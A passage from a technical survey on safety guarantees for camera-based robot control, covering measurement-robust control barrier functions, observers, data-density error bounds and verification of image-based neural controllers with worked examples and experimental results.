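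In the same example, the margin is larger than necessary far from the pillar. Close to the pillar, a small step changes the direction to it a lot, and L_b has to cover the whole safe set, so L_b is 1 per metre. The filter then subtracts 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 m/s at every distance, five times the amount needed at 5 m. The filter also adds up the worst cases of the three terms, even if no single state produces all three.

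The problem can be solved quickly in this form. The constraint now says that the length of the vector εL_b·u must be at most a linear function of u. Pairs of a number and a vector in which the number is at least the vector's length form a cone, so the problem is a second-order cone program. The permitted commands still form a convex set (the line segment between any two permitted commands contains only permitted commands), and a solver cannot get stuck at a command that is only locally the best. Dean and colleagues show how to write the problem in the standard form that existing solvers accept.

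### How much error a barrier can tolerate

A valid CBF may stop being valid once the margin is in place, because at some estimates no command may meet the tightened condition. Dean and colleagues derive when this cannot happen. The condition has a solution at the estimate ŝ if ε is smaller than at least one of two quantities:

- ‖b(ŝ)‖ / L_b. In this case a command in the right direction gains more safety than its own uncertainty costs, so a large enough command always works.
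- (a(ŝ) + α(B(ŝ))) / (L_a + L_α). In this case the machine can meet the condition with no command at all.

Designers want to know this for each true state before they build the perception system, and they cannot list all the estimates that it might produce. A sufficient condition in terms of the true state is

ε < ε̄(s) = max{ ‖b(s)‖ / (2L_b), (a(s) + α(B(s))) / (2(L_a + L_α)) }.

The factor of 2 arises because the error counts twice. The estimate can be ε away from the true state, so ‖b‖ can be εL_b smaller at the estimate than at the true state. It must still exceed the margin there, which is another εL_b. So ‖b(s)‖ must be greater than 2εL_b, and the same argument applies to the other expression.

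For the robot near the pillar, with α(B) = 0.5B as before, the formula gives a tolerable error equal to the larger of 0.5 m and (r − 1)/2, where r is the distance to the pillar's centre. This is 2 m at a distance of 5 m, and 0.5 m at the 1 m limit. For the wall robot, L_b is zero, so if the robot can reverse, the condition has a solution for any error, though the robot may back away from the wall instead of doing its task. If it cannot reverse, only the second expression applies, and the tolerable error is (d − 2)/2. A bound of 1 m is then sure to work only beyond 4 m, the distance at which an underestimate of 1 m already stops the robot.

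The assumed bound ε has to be at least as large as the real errors, or the proof doesn't hold, and smaller than ε̄(s), or the filter may have no solution. Perception therefore has to be accurate to within ε̄(s) at each safe state s, so the formula serves as a specification for perception and shows where accuracy matters most. Dean and colleagues use it to decide where to collect training images more densely ("Error bounds from smoothness and dense data"). A perception contract also states a requirement for each state, but it describes the estimates that one fixed controller can handle. The formula applies to any controller that proposes actions to the filter, but its single radius treats harmless and harmful errors alike.

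It also assumes that commands can be arbitrarily large, but every motor has a limit. Near the limit of the first expression, the command needed to meet the condition grows without bound.

### The simulated Segway

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over unless its motors keep correcting. In the safe set, the pitch angle stays within a fixed range around the balance point, and the maximum speed at which the Segway can tip towards the edge of that range falls to zero at the edge. A simple feedback controller proposes the torque.

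In one test, the researchers subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch angle and set ε = 0.2. The standard filter let the Segway leave the safe set, and the robust filter kept it inside from the same starting point.

The other test used a learned perception system. A fixed virtual camera filmed the Segway 15 times a second, and a kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new image and the training images, estimated the Segway's position and pitch angle. The training set had 800 labelled images from a grid of positions and angles. The labels contained random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as if they came from a cheap motion sensor. With ε = 0.2, the standard filter again failed and the robust filter again succeeded.

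The largest estimation error was 0.183 in the standard run and 0.201 in the robust run. The robust run slightly exceeded its assumed bound, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. The Segway probably stayed safe because the margin guards against a worst-case combination of errors that did not occur. Still, the excess shows how easily an error bound fails in practice. The researchers had tuned the regression to minimise its average error on held-out images, but the theorem depends on the largest error.

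The theorem and the experiment also differ in the Lipschitz constants. The researchers estimated them by computing the terms on a grid of states around the balance point and taking the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points. This slope can't exceed the true constant for the region, but it can be too low if a term changes more steeply between grid points. Any error in this method therefore makes the margin too small.

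The Segway also needs two barrier functions, one for tipping forwards and one for tipping backwards, but the formula for ε̄(s) covers only one. A large torque that satisfies one constraint violates the other, so a large command can't compensate for a large error. Dean and colleagues derive a separate formula for this case. Their two constraints imply that, if α is linear, the tolerable error can't exceed a limit proportional to the width of the permitted pitch range.

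Engineers often relax the constraint by a slack variable δ and add a large penalty pδ² to the cost. The program then always has a solution, and the filter violates the safety condition only to the extent that doing so lowers the total cost. If δ stays small, existing theory gives a bound on how far the machine can leave the safe set, but the invariance theorem no longer applies.

The slack variable also affects whether the controller is known to be continuous. The safety theorem requires a Lipschitz continuous controller, but the continuity proof for the ordinary filter does not carry over because the new constraint is not smooth. Dean and colleagues prove continuity for the version with slack and leave the strict version to future work. Since the version with slack may violate the safety condition, neither version is proven to satisfy both that condition and the continuity requirement.

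The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that each camera measurement is free of random noise and determines the whole state by itself. A still image can show how far a Segway leans but not how fast it is tipping, and the safe set depends on both. In the simulation, the regression estimated only position and pitch angle.

### A real Segway with limited motors

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reports the first hardware experiment with MR-CBFs. The task was the same as the wall robot's, but with real physics. A modified Segway drove forwards at its top speed of 1 m/s and had to keep its position below 2 m, so B = 2 − x.

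The filter needs a smaller set of states than this B defines, containing only those from which the Segway can always stop in time. A Segway has to lean back to brake, and to lean back it must first roll its wheels forwards. If it is too close to the limit and moving too fast, no torque will stop it in time, although its position is still safe.

Cosner and colleagues constructed this set using a method called backup sets. It starts from a small set of states in which a known backup controller keeps the machine safe. For the Segway, this controller balances it upright. The larger set contains every state from which the backup controller would bring the machine into the small set within a fixed time (here 1 second) without breaking the safety limit on the way. The machine can use other controls as long as it stays in the larger set.

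The filter simulates the backup controller forwards from the estimated state and imposes a barrier condition at several times along the simulated path and another at its end. A small extra margin covers the times in between. The filter then subtracts the terms in ε from each condition, as before.

An Intel RealSense T265, which combines stereo images with motion sensing, supplied the position. Wheel encoders and an inertial sensor supplied the speed, pitch angle and pitch rate, which the researchers treated as accurate. They compared the camera's position estimates with a motion-capture system and chose ε = 0.4 m as an upper bound on the error. The cone program ran on the vehicle 250 times a second, with the torque limited to 20 newton metres in either direction.

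With the non-robust version of the backup filter, the estimated position stayed safe but the true position passed the limit after 6.7 seconds. With the robust version, both stayed safe. A simulation with a constant position error of 0.4 m gave the same result, with the non-robust filter failing after 3 seconds.

The experiment shows that the program is fast enough for real hardware and that a camera error can push an ordinary filter over the limit. It is weaker evidence for the guarantee, because the researchers found some of the Lipschitz constants by sampling states in simulation, and their theorem assumes that a suitable command exists at every state in the set. They left determining when such a command exists to future work.

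The camera also does not fit the assumption that a measurement depends only on the current state. It tracks position by odometry, which adds up many small movements, so its estimate depends on the whole path. Odometry errors tend to grow with distance, so a bound of 0.4 m estimated from short runs may not hold on long ones.

### From single images to observers

Control engineers normally use an observer to estimate quantities that a sensor doesn't measure. An observer is a program that carries an estimate forward in time using a model of the machine's motion and corrects it with each new measurement. A Kalman filter, for example, weighs the model against the measurement according to their uncertainties. An observer can work out speed from a series of positions, but its error depends on the past as well as on the current image, so the single-measurement theorem does not cover it.

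*Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2022) gives two ways to combine observers with barrier functions. Both allow bounded sensor noise and bounded disturbances in the motion.

The first uses an observer whose error stays below a known function M(t) that never increases. The filter keeps B(ŝ) at or above L_B·M(t), where L_B is the Lipschitz constant of B, so B is not negative at the true state. This margin shrinks as the observer settles. Suppose the wall robot's distance error is at most 1 m at the start, and this bound decays as e^(−t). The robot needs an initial estimate of at least 3 m. After that, the estimated distance d̂ only has to shrink no faster than 0.5(d̂ − 2) metres per second, which is the ordinary rule for a robot with perfect perception. The rule needs no extra margin here because the error bound decays faster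 than the rule lets d̂ approach 2 m. With persistent sensor noise, M(t) levels off above zero, and the ordinary rule eventually stops being sufficient.

The second approach works with any observer that supplies a set guaranteed to contain the true state, and chooses a command that is safe for every state in the set. This is the ideal filter that Dean and colleagues found hard to compute. Agrawal and Panagou make it a quadratic program by bounding each term of the barrier condition over the set. They assume that each input's effect on B has the same sign at every state in the set, so the safer direction for each input is known. They also prove that the resulting controller is Lipschitz continuous.

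They tested the second approach on a small Crazyflie quadrotor that flew a figure of eight across a physical barrier. The drone slowed near the barrier but still crashed with the ordinary filter, while the new filter kept it clear. Here too the experiment did not fully meet the theorem's assumptions. They assumed that the true state lay in the Kalman filter's 99.8 per cent confidence interval, which would exclude it one time in 500 even with a perfect noise model. They also estimated the size of the disturbances from a hovering drone. The position came from an external motion-capture system, so the experiment tested the observer theory but not learned perception.

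*Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deals with limits that a command affects only indirectly, as a braking force affects distance by first changing speed. For linear systems, the safety condition depends on particular weighted sums of the state's components, and the proposed observers estimate these sums directly rather than the whole state. The proof needs only a one-sided error bound, which limits how far the estimate can overstate safety. The wall robot's contract was also one-sided, because only overestimates of distance were dangerous.

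Motor limits make the problem harder, because the filter must ensure that a safe command will still exist later. If it uses a backup controller, it has to predict the machine's path from an uncertain starting point, and the backup controller will act on future estimates that are also wrong. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) surround the predicted path of the estimate with an envelope that contains the true path, and require the whole envelope to be safe. They prove that a safe command within the motor limits then always exists. The theorem assumes bounded sensor noise, an observer with a known error bound and an exact model of the machine's motion. They tested the method in simulation.

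All these guarantees rest on a worst-case bound. Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, argue that a fixed worst-case bound makes control too cautious where perception is good. The theorem of Dean and colleagues allows a bound that varies with the image, but both Segway studies used a constant. Walia and colleagues replace the bound with a Kalman filter's mean and covariance, and require the average of the worst 0.1 per cent of outcomes to be safe. Their filter also models sensor noise that grows with the measured value.

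They simulated a one-dimensional system with a limit at 5.0 and measurements about 10 per cent too high on average. With a Kalman filter that ignored this pattern, the true position never went past 4.64, because the filter consistently overestimated it. With the new filter it reached 4.96, still within the limit. In a second simulation, of a vehicle on a winding path, about 14 per cent of runs failed with the ordinary filter and none with the new one. However, the new filter had the correct noise model in both simulations. A learned perception system has no such model unless somebody estimates it, so the approach replaces an assumed bound with an assumed distribution.

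### Large errors around obstacles

Errors are harder to handle around obstacles than in front of a wall. If the robot's position is uncertain enough, the same sideways command may avoid a pillar from one possible position and hit it from another. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares two groups of filters on this problem. Point-based filters, which include MR-CBFs, evaluate the condition at the estimate and subtract a margin. Set-based filters look for a command that is safe at every possible state, which can keep the robot from committing to either side of the obstacle ("What wide bounds cost").

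Rober and colleagues note that a valid CBF does not guarantee a valid MR-CBF, and that an MR-CBF becomes harder to find as the error grows. They do not test the MR-CBF, and the point-based filters they do test have weaker guarantees. R-CBF, for example, uses margins that do not change with the size of the error. R-CBF-QP adjusts its margins but, beyond a certain error, guarantees safety only for an enlarged version of the safe set.

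The paper's own filter, DMR-CBF, takes the worst case over all possible states for the terms that don't involve the command, a(s) + α(B(s)), but uses the estimate for b(s). This removes the term that grows with ‖u‖ from the MR-CBF condition. After choosing a command, the filter can compute how much less effective that command could be at any other possible state. If the command's margin covers the difference, the condition holds at the true state. If not, the filter does not guarantee the condition for that step. A second version, NMR-CBF, replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network trained on simulated runs and has no formal guarantee.

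They simulated 1,000 flights of a quadrotor past an obstacle at each error level ε. The results for some of the filters were:

| Filter | Unsafe runs, ε = 0.1 | Unsafe runs, ε = 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| R-CBF-QP (point-based) | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| Duality CBF (set-based) | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
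| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

When perception errors are small, the choice of filter makes little difference, and even the standard CBF fails in only one of 1,000 flights. At larger errors, the adaptive point-based filter is almost as unsafe as no correction. The filter without a formal guarantee has the same safety record as the filters with proofs, but 1,000 simulated flights cannot rule out rare failures.

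Rober and colleagues also ran the learned filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that walked past two obstacles using only its own odometry. The odometry underestimated the distance walked by up to 18 per cent, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot collided in 3 of 10 runs with the standard filter and in none with the learned filter. The researchers had measured the drift in earlier test runs and set the error bound to cover both the drift as it grew during each run and the sideways error.

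## Error bounds from smoothness and dense data

Every guarantee so far takes an error bound as given. The Segway researchers got theirs from test runs, which measure the error only at the states the runs visited. To bound the error at the states in between, engineers have to assume something about it, and the simplest assumption is that it changes slowly as the machine moves. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, by Sarah Dean, Nikolai Matni, Benjamin Recht and Vickie Ye, relies on this assumption.

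### From training states to the states between them

The analysis covers a machine with known linear dynamics, so the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, plus a disturbance. The camera image depends on the state alone, and the learned perception map estimates only part of the state, such as the position but not the speed. The perception error is then a fixed function of the state, e(s).

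Suppose engineers have measured the error at a training state s₀, and that within a radius r of s₀ it differs from that value by at most m per unit of distance:

‖e(s) − e(s₀)‖ ≤ m‖s − s₀‖.

The error at any state s within that radius is then at most the error at s₀ plus the most it can have changed on the way:

‖e(s)‖ ≤ ‖e(s₀)‖ + m‖s − s₀‖.

If the wall robot's network is wrong by 0.1 m in a training image taken at 3 m, and the slope m is 0.5, then at 3.2 m it is wrong by at most 0.2 m. Around each training state there is a region in which this error bound stays below a chosen limit. The engineers can rely on perception to that accuracy anywhere in the union of these regions.

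### Estimating the slope

Nobody knows m in advance. The researchers propose taking many more labelled images around each training state, computing the slope from the training state to each of them, and keeping the largest, m̂. The true maximum may lie between two samples, so they add a margin. If every state in the region is within a distance η of some sample, then

m ≤ m̂(1 + η/τ) + Lη/τ.

Here L is a Lipschitz constant for the error in the region. The steepest slope must also occur at least a distance τ from the training state. Suppose the wall robot's engineers sample 0.5 m to either side of 3 m, find m̂ = 0.4, and have η = 1 cm, τ = 20 cm and L = 1.6. The formula gives 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.5.

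The method also requires a value for the constant L, which limits the slope between every pair of states. This is a stronger assumption than m, which limits only slopes from the training state. The researchers acknowledge that estimating L takes further smoothness assumptions. Sampling therefore tightens a rough limit on the error's steepness, here from 1.6 to 0.5, but cannot produce a limit from data alone.

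The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Covering a ball of radius r to within η takes about (r/η)ⁿ samples in n dimensions. The wall robot needs 50 images around its training state. With 10 points a side, two dimensions need 100 images and six need a million. A drone's camera has six dimensions (three of position and three of orientation), so at 30 images a second, collecting the images for one training state would take more than nine hours. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, so a sharper camera needs no more samples.

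### The circular argument and its solution

The error bound holds only near the training data. The controller acts on the estimates, so it keeps the machine near the data only if the error is small. Proving that the error is small therefore requires proving that the machine stays near the data, and vice versa.

The researchers break the circle with a condition on the controller's sensitivity to error, Φ. This is the furthest that perception errors of size at most 1 can push the machine from the path it would follow with perfect perception. Because the system is linear, errors of size at most E push it at most ΦE. Let R₀ be the largest error at the training states and D₀ the furthest the machine would stray from the training data with perfect perception. If E is the largest error and D the largest distance from the data, then

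E ≤ R₀ + mD and D ≤ D₀ + ΦE.

Substituting one into the other gives

D ≤ (D₀ + ΦR₀) / (1 − mΦ),

provided that mΦ is less than 1. The error bound holds only within the radius r, so the right-hand side must be at most r. Solving for Φ gives the condition

Φ ≤ (1 − D₀/r) / (m + R₀/r).

By the theorem, a controller that meets this condition keeps the machine in the region where perception is reliable, and the error never exceeds (mD₀ + R₀)/(1 − mΦ). The paper prints D₀ instead of mD₀, but the steps of its proof give mD₀, and the printed bound would be too small for slopes above 1.

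As with the induction in the first section, the argument is not circular, because each state depends only on earlier errors.

The wall robot from the earlier example should stop at 3 m and uses v = 0.5(d̂ − 3). A constant error of 1 m makes it settle 1 m from its target, and its sensitivity Φ is exactly 1. Suppose it starts within 5 cm of the target, with r = 0.5 m, R₀ = 0.1 m and m = 0.5. The condition then allows a sensitivity of up to about 1.29, so this controller passes. The error never exceeds 0.25 m, and the robot stays between 2.7 and 3.3 m, well clear of the 2 m limit.

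The requirement that mΦ be less than 1, which for this robot means that m must be below 1, also has a physical meaning. If the error falls by 1 metre for every metre the robot moves away from the wall, the estimate stays the same wherever the robot is, so no controller can use it to hold a position.

Worst-case conditions like this one are often stricter than necessary, but the researchers proved that, for a class of linear systems, this one cannot be relaxed in general. If the sensitivity reaches 1/m, there is an error function with slope m that makes the target unstable, even if perception is perfect at the target. Their example is a mass moved by a force, with a standard Kalman filter and linear feedback. A particular system may have a less harmful error function, but a designer who knows only the slope cannot count on that.

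The condition can go straight into the design of the controller. For a machine that follows a series of waypoints, it becomes

(m + R₀/r)Φ + (Δ/r)T + ρ/r ≤ 1,

where Δ is the largest step between waypoints, T is how far the machine lags per unit of step, and ρ is how far the route lies from the training data. A more ambitious route or a worse network uses up more of the total. Reducing Φ makes the controller trust its measurements less, which usually increases T. The best controller under this constraint is the solution of a convex problem, using a technique called system level synthesis that optimises the machine's responses to disturbances and errors directly.

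### Driving a simulated car by camera

The researchers tested the method on two sets of images. The simple set had 64-by-64-pixel images of a blurry white circle on a black background, and a linear map estimated the circle's position. The other set had 800-by-600-pixel images from the dashboard camera of a car in the driving simulator CARLA. The car moved like a mass pushed in two directions, which keeps the dynamics linear but leaves out steering.

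A small convolutional network and a visual odometry system each estimated the car's position. The network was trained on about 30,000 images around a single route. The odometry system matched visible features with those in a database of about 200 images taken at known positions. For both systems, the error grew with distance from the nearest training point at a limited rate, as the theory assumes.

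Standard controllers, which treated perception error as ordinary sensor noise, drove the car away from the training data until perception failed. Controllers with the sensitivity condition kept it near the data. The conference poster for *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* adds that failures were rarer with visual odometry than with the network, and links this to the different slopes of the two error functions.

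The results show the median and quartiles of 200 runs, which give little information about the worst run, the one the theorem concerns. Visual odometry may also violate the smoothness assumption when feature matching fails. The researchers saw no unsafe behaviour with their controller and suggest that such failures did not occur.

*VISION-SLS* (2026) extends this approach by designing the path and the controller together, so the machine can detour through states where perception is accurate. In a driving test with a one-tenth-scale car model and laser range measurements, the method was safe in every run, while an earlier method had reported 93 per cent. The guarantee still depends on a valid upper bound on perception error, which the method calibrates from data.

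### Dense data instead of a cautious controller

Dean (2021), in *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, concludes that a perception loop behaves well if either the controller is designed to withstand perception errors or the training data are dense enough. She and Recht had already worked out the dense-data case in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, where the controller treats the state estimate as if it were the true state.

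Their perception map is a weighted average. For a new image, it finds the training images that lie within a distance γ of it, pixel by pixel, and averages their position labels. The labels come from a simple sensor whose noise is bounded and zero on average, so training does not need the exact state. With high probability, the error at a given image is at most roughly

Kγ + σ/√N,

where N measures how many training images lie nearby, σ grows with the label noise, and K limits how fast the true position can change from one image to the next. A larger γ brings in more images and averages out more noise, but it also brings in images from further away. Everything in the bound can be computed from the training data except K, which is another smoothness constant.

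To collect enough images throughout a region, the researchers repeatedly reset the machine, use the noisy sensor to steer it towards a random target, and record an image there. They prove that this gives one error bound for the whole sampled region. They avoid the circular argument described earlier by sampling a region larger than the one the machine is meant to use. The extra margin must be at least the error bound times the controller's sensitivity.

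As the number of training images T grows, the upper bound on the gap between this controller's cost and its cost with perfect perception shrinks like T^(−1/(p+4)), where p is the number of state variables that affect the image. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data for p = 2 and 1,024 times as much for p = 6.

Two CARLA simulations with 2,000 training images each showed the effect of sparse training data. In one, a drone with a downward-facing camera was trained on circles with radii of 35 to 45 m. It followed an ellipse with half-axes of 38 and 40 m, but failed when the shorter half-axis was 32 m, outside the sampled ring. Its errors grew as it entered the sparse area, and it left the region covered by the data. It briefly regained accurate estimates but did not recover.

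In the other simulation, a car lost control on a route that lay entirely inside the sampled ring. A dashboard image depends on heading as well as position, and the training runs had covered few headings at each position. A plot of the training positions would have shown good coverage because it would have left out heading. A mapping system that added new images as it drove did not fail on this route.

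### More data near the edge of the safe set

Data need not be equally dense everywhere. For measurement-robust control barrier functions, Dean and colleagues combine the same type of error bound with the tolerable error ε̄(s) from the previous section. The filter always has a solution if the number of training images within a distance γ of each safe state s satisfies

N(s) > (σ / (ε̄(s) − Kγ))².

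For a wall robot that cannot reverse, ε̄ is (d − 2)/2. With the illustrative values K = 0.5, γ = 0.2 m and σ = 1 m, the requirement is:

| True distance | Tolerable error | Training images needed within 20 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 4 m | 1 |
| 3 m | 0.5 m | 7 |
| 2.5 m | 0.25 m | 45 |
| 2.2 m | 0.1 m | no number is enough |

Halving γ to 10 cm makes 2.2 m possible, but requires more than 400 images in a stretch of 20 cm. At exactly 2 m the tolerable error is zero, and no amount of data suffices. The machine therefore has to collect most of its images where a mistake during collection is most dangerous. Dean and colleagues trained their simulated Segway on a grid of states, so their experiment did not test this uneven sampling. They also describe the error bound as a simplified model, because most analyses of machine learning concern average error rather than error at individual points.

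Another way to save data is to choose samples during the design. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* describes a statistical model (a Gaussian process) that gives, for each estimate, a set of states that contains the true one with high confidence. Its adaptive sampling procedure improves this model and the controller together. Conformal methods don't assume smoothness, but they give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a worst-case bound (see "Conformal sets of possible states").

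### Hard cases for the assumptions

All these results assume that the same state always produces nearly the same image. On a real road, a car at one position sees different images at noon, at dusk and behind a lorry. The four researchers note that many of their results extend to disturbances that change the perception map's output by a bounded amount, such as random pixel noise, changes in brightness curves and small occlusions. Fog or low sun may have much larger effects.

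Engineers could treat sun angle and fog density as extra state variables and sample them too. With 10 sample points per variable, each added variable multiplies the number of images by ten, and each other vehicle adds several variables. Even with more data, the theorem relies on the controller to keep the machine near its training states, and no controller can keep the weather near its training values. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses images unlike the training data, and describes measurement-robust barrier functions as covering static, bounded errors. The controller's behaviour can also change which images the network sees ("When calibration data do not match operation").

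Dean and Recht also assume that each camera position gives a unique image, which they consider reasonable in surroundings with enough visible features. A robot facing a blank white wall that fills its view sees almost the same image at every distance, so its estimate barely changes as it moves. This is the case of slope 1 above.

The assumption of a limited slope is doubtful for networks that detect objects. A detector typically reports an object only when its confidence passes a threshold, so a small movement can make a vehicle vanish from its output. The lemma still holds for some errors that jump, because it compares each state only with the training state. But if the wall robot's estimate jumps by 3 m at a point 0.3 m from the training state, m is about 10, and the theorem then requires a sensitivity below 0.1, which the wall robot cannot achieve. Jumps are a bigger problem for the slope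 estimate, because an error that jumps has no finite L. If the network misreads the distance only in a band 5 mm wide, samples 2 cm apart can miss the band, and m̂ will be misleadingly small.

Dean and Recht saw such errors in their own tests. Visual odometry was very accurate at many positions but had scattered large errors where it matched the wrong features. Averaging nearby images gave smoother errors, so it fit the theory better even though visual odometry was typically more accurate. Recent work still assumes smoothness. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026), on the safety of robot policies learned from demonstrations, assumes that the features a fixed image network computes are Lipschitz in the robot's state, and derives the smoothness of its safety condition from that.

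The training data also need labels. A simulator supplies the true state exactly, and a laboratory can use motion capture, but a road vehicle has to rely on another sensor. Dean and Recht's averaging removes that sensor's noise only if the noise is zero on average. If a satellite receiver reports positions 0.3 m too far to the left along one street, the network learns the same offset there, and more images from that street don't reduce it. A slope measured against those labels wouldn't reveal the error either, because a constant offset doesn't change the slope.

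## Proving a bound with a model of the camera

The bounds in the previous section come from labelled images and an assumption about how fast the error changes between them. Another approach is to model how the camera produces images. Suppose a function G(s, z) gives the image for the true state s and conditions z, such as the brightness of the light. The network's estimate, h(G(s, z)), then depends on only a few numbers, and a program can compute every estimate possible over a range of states. Engineers can then prove the error bound, or the safety of the whole loop, for the modelled camera.

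### Cameras written as geometry

Suppose the wall in front of the robot has a black stripe 1 m tall. In a pinhole camera, the simplest geometric model of a camera, an object's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. Suppose that at a distance of d metres the stripe is 20/d pixels tall, rounded down to whole pixels. It is 2 pixels tall at 10 m and 10 pixels tall at 2 m, so the camera can produce only nine different images between these distances.

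An engineer can run the network on all nine images and compare its estimates with the perception contract. An eight-pixel stripe means the distance is between 2.22 and 2.5 m, and the contract permits any estimate up to 6.44 m. A nine-pixel stripe can mean any distance between 2 and 2.22 m, so the network must return 2 m or less, and the robot may stop up to 22 cm early as a result. If the network passes all nine checks, the robot is safe, and the proof doesn't need an assumed error bound.

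Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, applied this idea to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. They modelled the runway as two straight edges, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long, and the image as 16 by 16 black or white pixels. They wanted to write the camera as a ReLU network, a neural network that computes a piecewise-linear function, because verification tools handle such networks well. Perspective involves division by distance, which a ReLU network can't compute exactly, so they described the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image. For the wall robot, this would mean working with 20/d instead of d.

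In these coordinates, a pixel lights up if the runway edge crosses one of its four sides, and checking this only requires comparing the signs of linear expressions. A ReLU network with hand-set weights can do the check. It needs 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge, or about 35,000 in total, while the controller that reads the image has 256.

The proof has two steps. The first calculates how much the controller's command can vary within a small region of states before some path could reach an unsafe state. The second uses a network verifier to check, region by region, that the camera model and controller together stay within that limit. The second step took 76 seconds per region on average, so the full grid of 4,096 regions would take about 86 hours.

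Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller passed, but the requirement was weak. The aircraft had to avoid one specified combination of position and pitch over 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the permitted variation in the pitch command was 1.1 radians (63 degrees) per second. Their model has no image noise, and they did not compare its images with real ones.

Mitra and colleagues describe a more general geometric method in their survey. It builds the scene from triangles and keeps the camera model separate, so engineers can change the scene without rebuilding the camera model. The verifier divides the vehicle's positions into image-invariant regions, and the camera records the same image from every position in a region. For the wall robot, the distances from 2.22 to 2.5 m form one such region. There can be as many regions as there are possible images, and the method took about an hour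 on scenes with 800 triangle edges. A later version uses interval images, each of which represents a set of images, and scales much better.

### Learned image generators

Skid marks and worn paint are hard to describe with formulas, so Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a network to generate the images. Their aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 m/s and steers using a camera on its wing. Its state is its distance from the centreline and its heading error. They recorded 10,000 images in the flight simulator X-Plane, converted them to greyscale and shrank them to 8 by 16 pixels, the input size of the perception network.

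The researchers used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from recorded ones. The generator received the aircraft's state and two latent variables, extra numbers that account for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. Most verification tools required plain fully connected networks, so the researchers trained a smaller one, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the generator.

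Joined together, the generator and perception network turn four numbers into a state estimate. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell and any latent values could cause, and used these to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also settles near the centre within 16 seconds. The proof was inconclusive when the aircraft was near the edges and pointed outwards, probably because the aircraft could not turn in time.

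The early results showed that the generator often drew images with artefacts when a latent variable was close to −1 or 1, the ends of its range. The researchers cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36 per cent of the possible latent values from the proof. By their measure, this did not significantly reduce the generator's quality.

### Errors that grow from step to step

A proof about a loop has to follow the state over many steps, and each step adds some imprecision. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identified two causes of this imprecision.

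First, the method of Katz and colleagues treats the state and the command as unrelated within a cell. If the wall robot has perfect perception and is between 3 and 4 m from the wall, its speed is between 0.5 and 1 m/s. If the verifier combines any distance with any speed, it computes a range of 2.9 to 3.95 m for the robot's distance after 0.1 seconds. The correct range is 2.95 to 3.9 m, because a robot at 3 m never drives at the speed meant for 4 m. Cai and colleagues avoid this by analysing the generator, the controller and the equations of motion as one function.

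The other cause is rounding. After each step, the verifier expands the set of reachable states to include all of every cell that the set touches. Cai and colleagues studied a car that has to brake for a stopped vehicle, with cells 0.6 m long and 0.3 m/s wide. In the slowest cells, the car moves at most 1.5 cm in one step of 0.05 seconds, but that is enough to touch the next cell. The verifier then assumes the car could be anywhere in that cell, so the next step reaches the cell after it. After about five seconds, a car that was almost stationary 60 m away appears able to hit the obstacle. The researchers could not prove any cell safe with this method.

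They address this by analysing several steps as one large network and rounding only at the end. With three steps at a time, they proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. In simulation, they found crashes in 3,463 cells, and the remaining 3,868 stayed undecided. When they halved the control rate to 10 decisions a second, only 7.4 per cent of cells stayed undecided, because the car moves further between roundings. The slower controller was slightly worse, with 1.7 per cent more cells containing crashes.

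Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all the undecided cells at the original rate. Their procedure first simulates many starting points in each cell to look for crashes. It then computes the reachable states forwards, splitting difficult cells into smaller ones. For the cells that remain, it also computes backwards which states could lead to a collision, and checks that the forward set contains none of them. This backward step decided 3,774 of the 6,536 cells proved safe.

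| Camera model | Verifier | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 (stated for 10 Hz) |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A world model is a network that learns to generate what a system would observe. The one in the last row has only 29,000 parameters. The state determines the geometry of its images, and each of its latent variables, unlike the GAN's, stands for a physical quantity, so an engineer can see which conditions a proof covers. The procedure had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing the benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

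### How large a perception network can be

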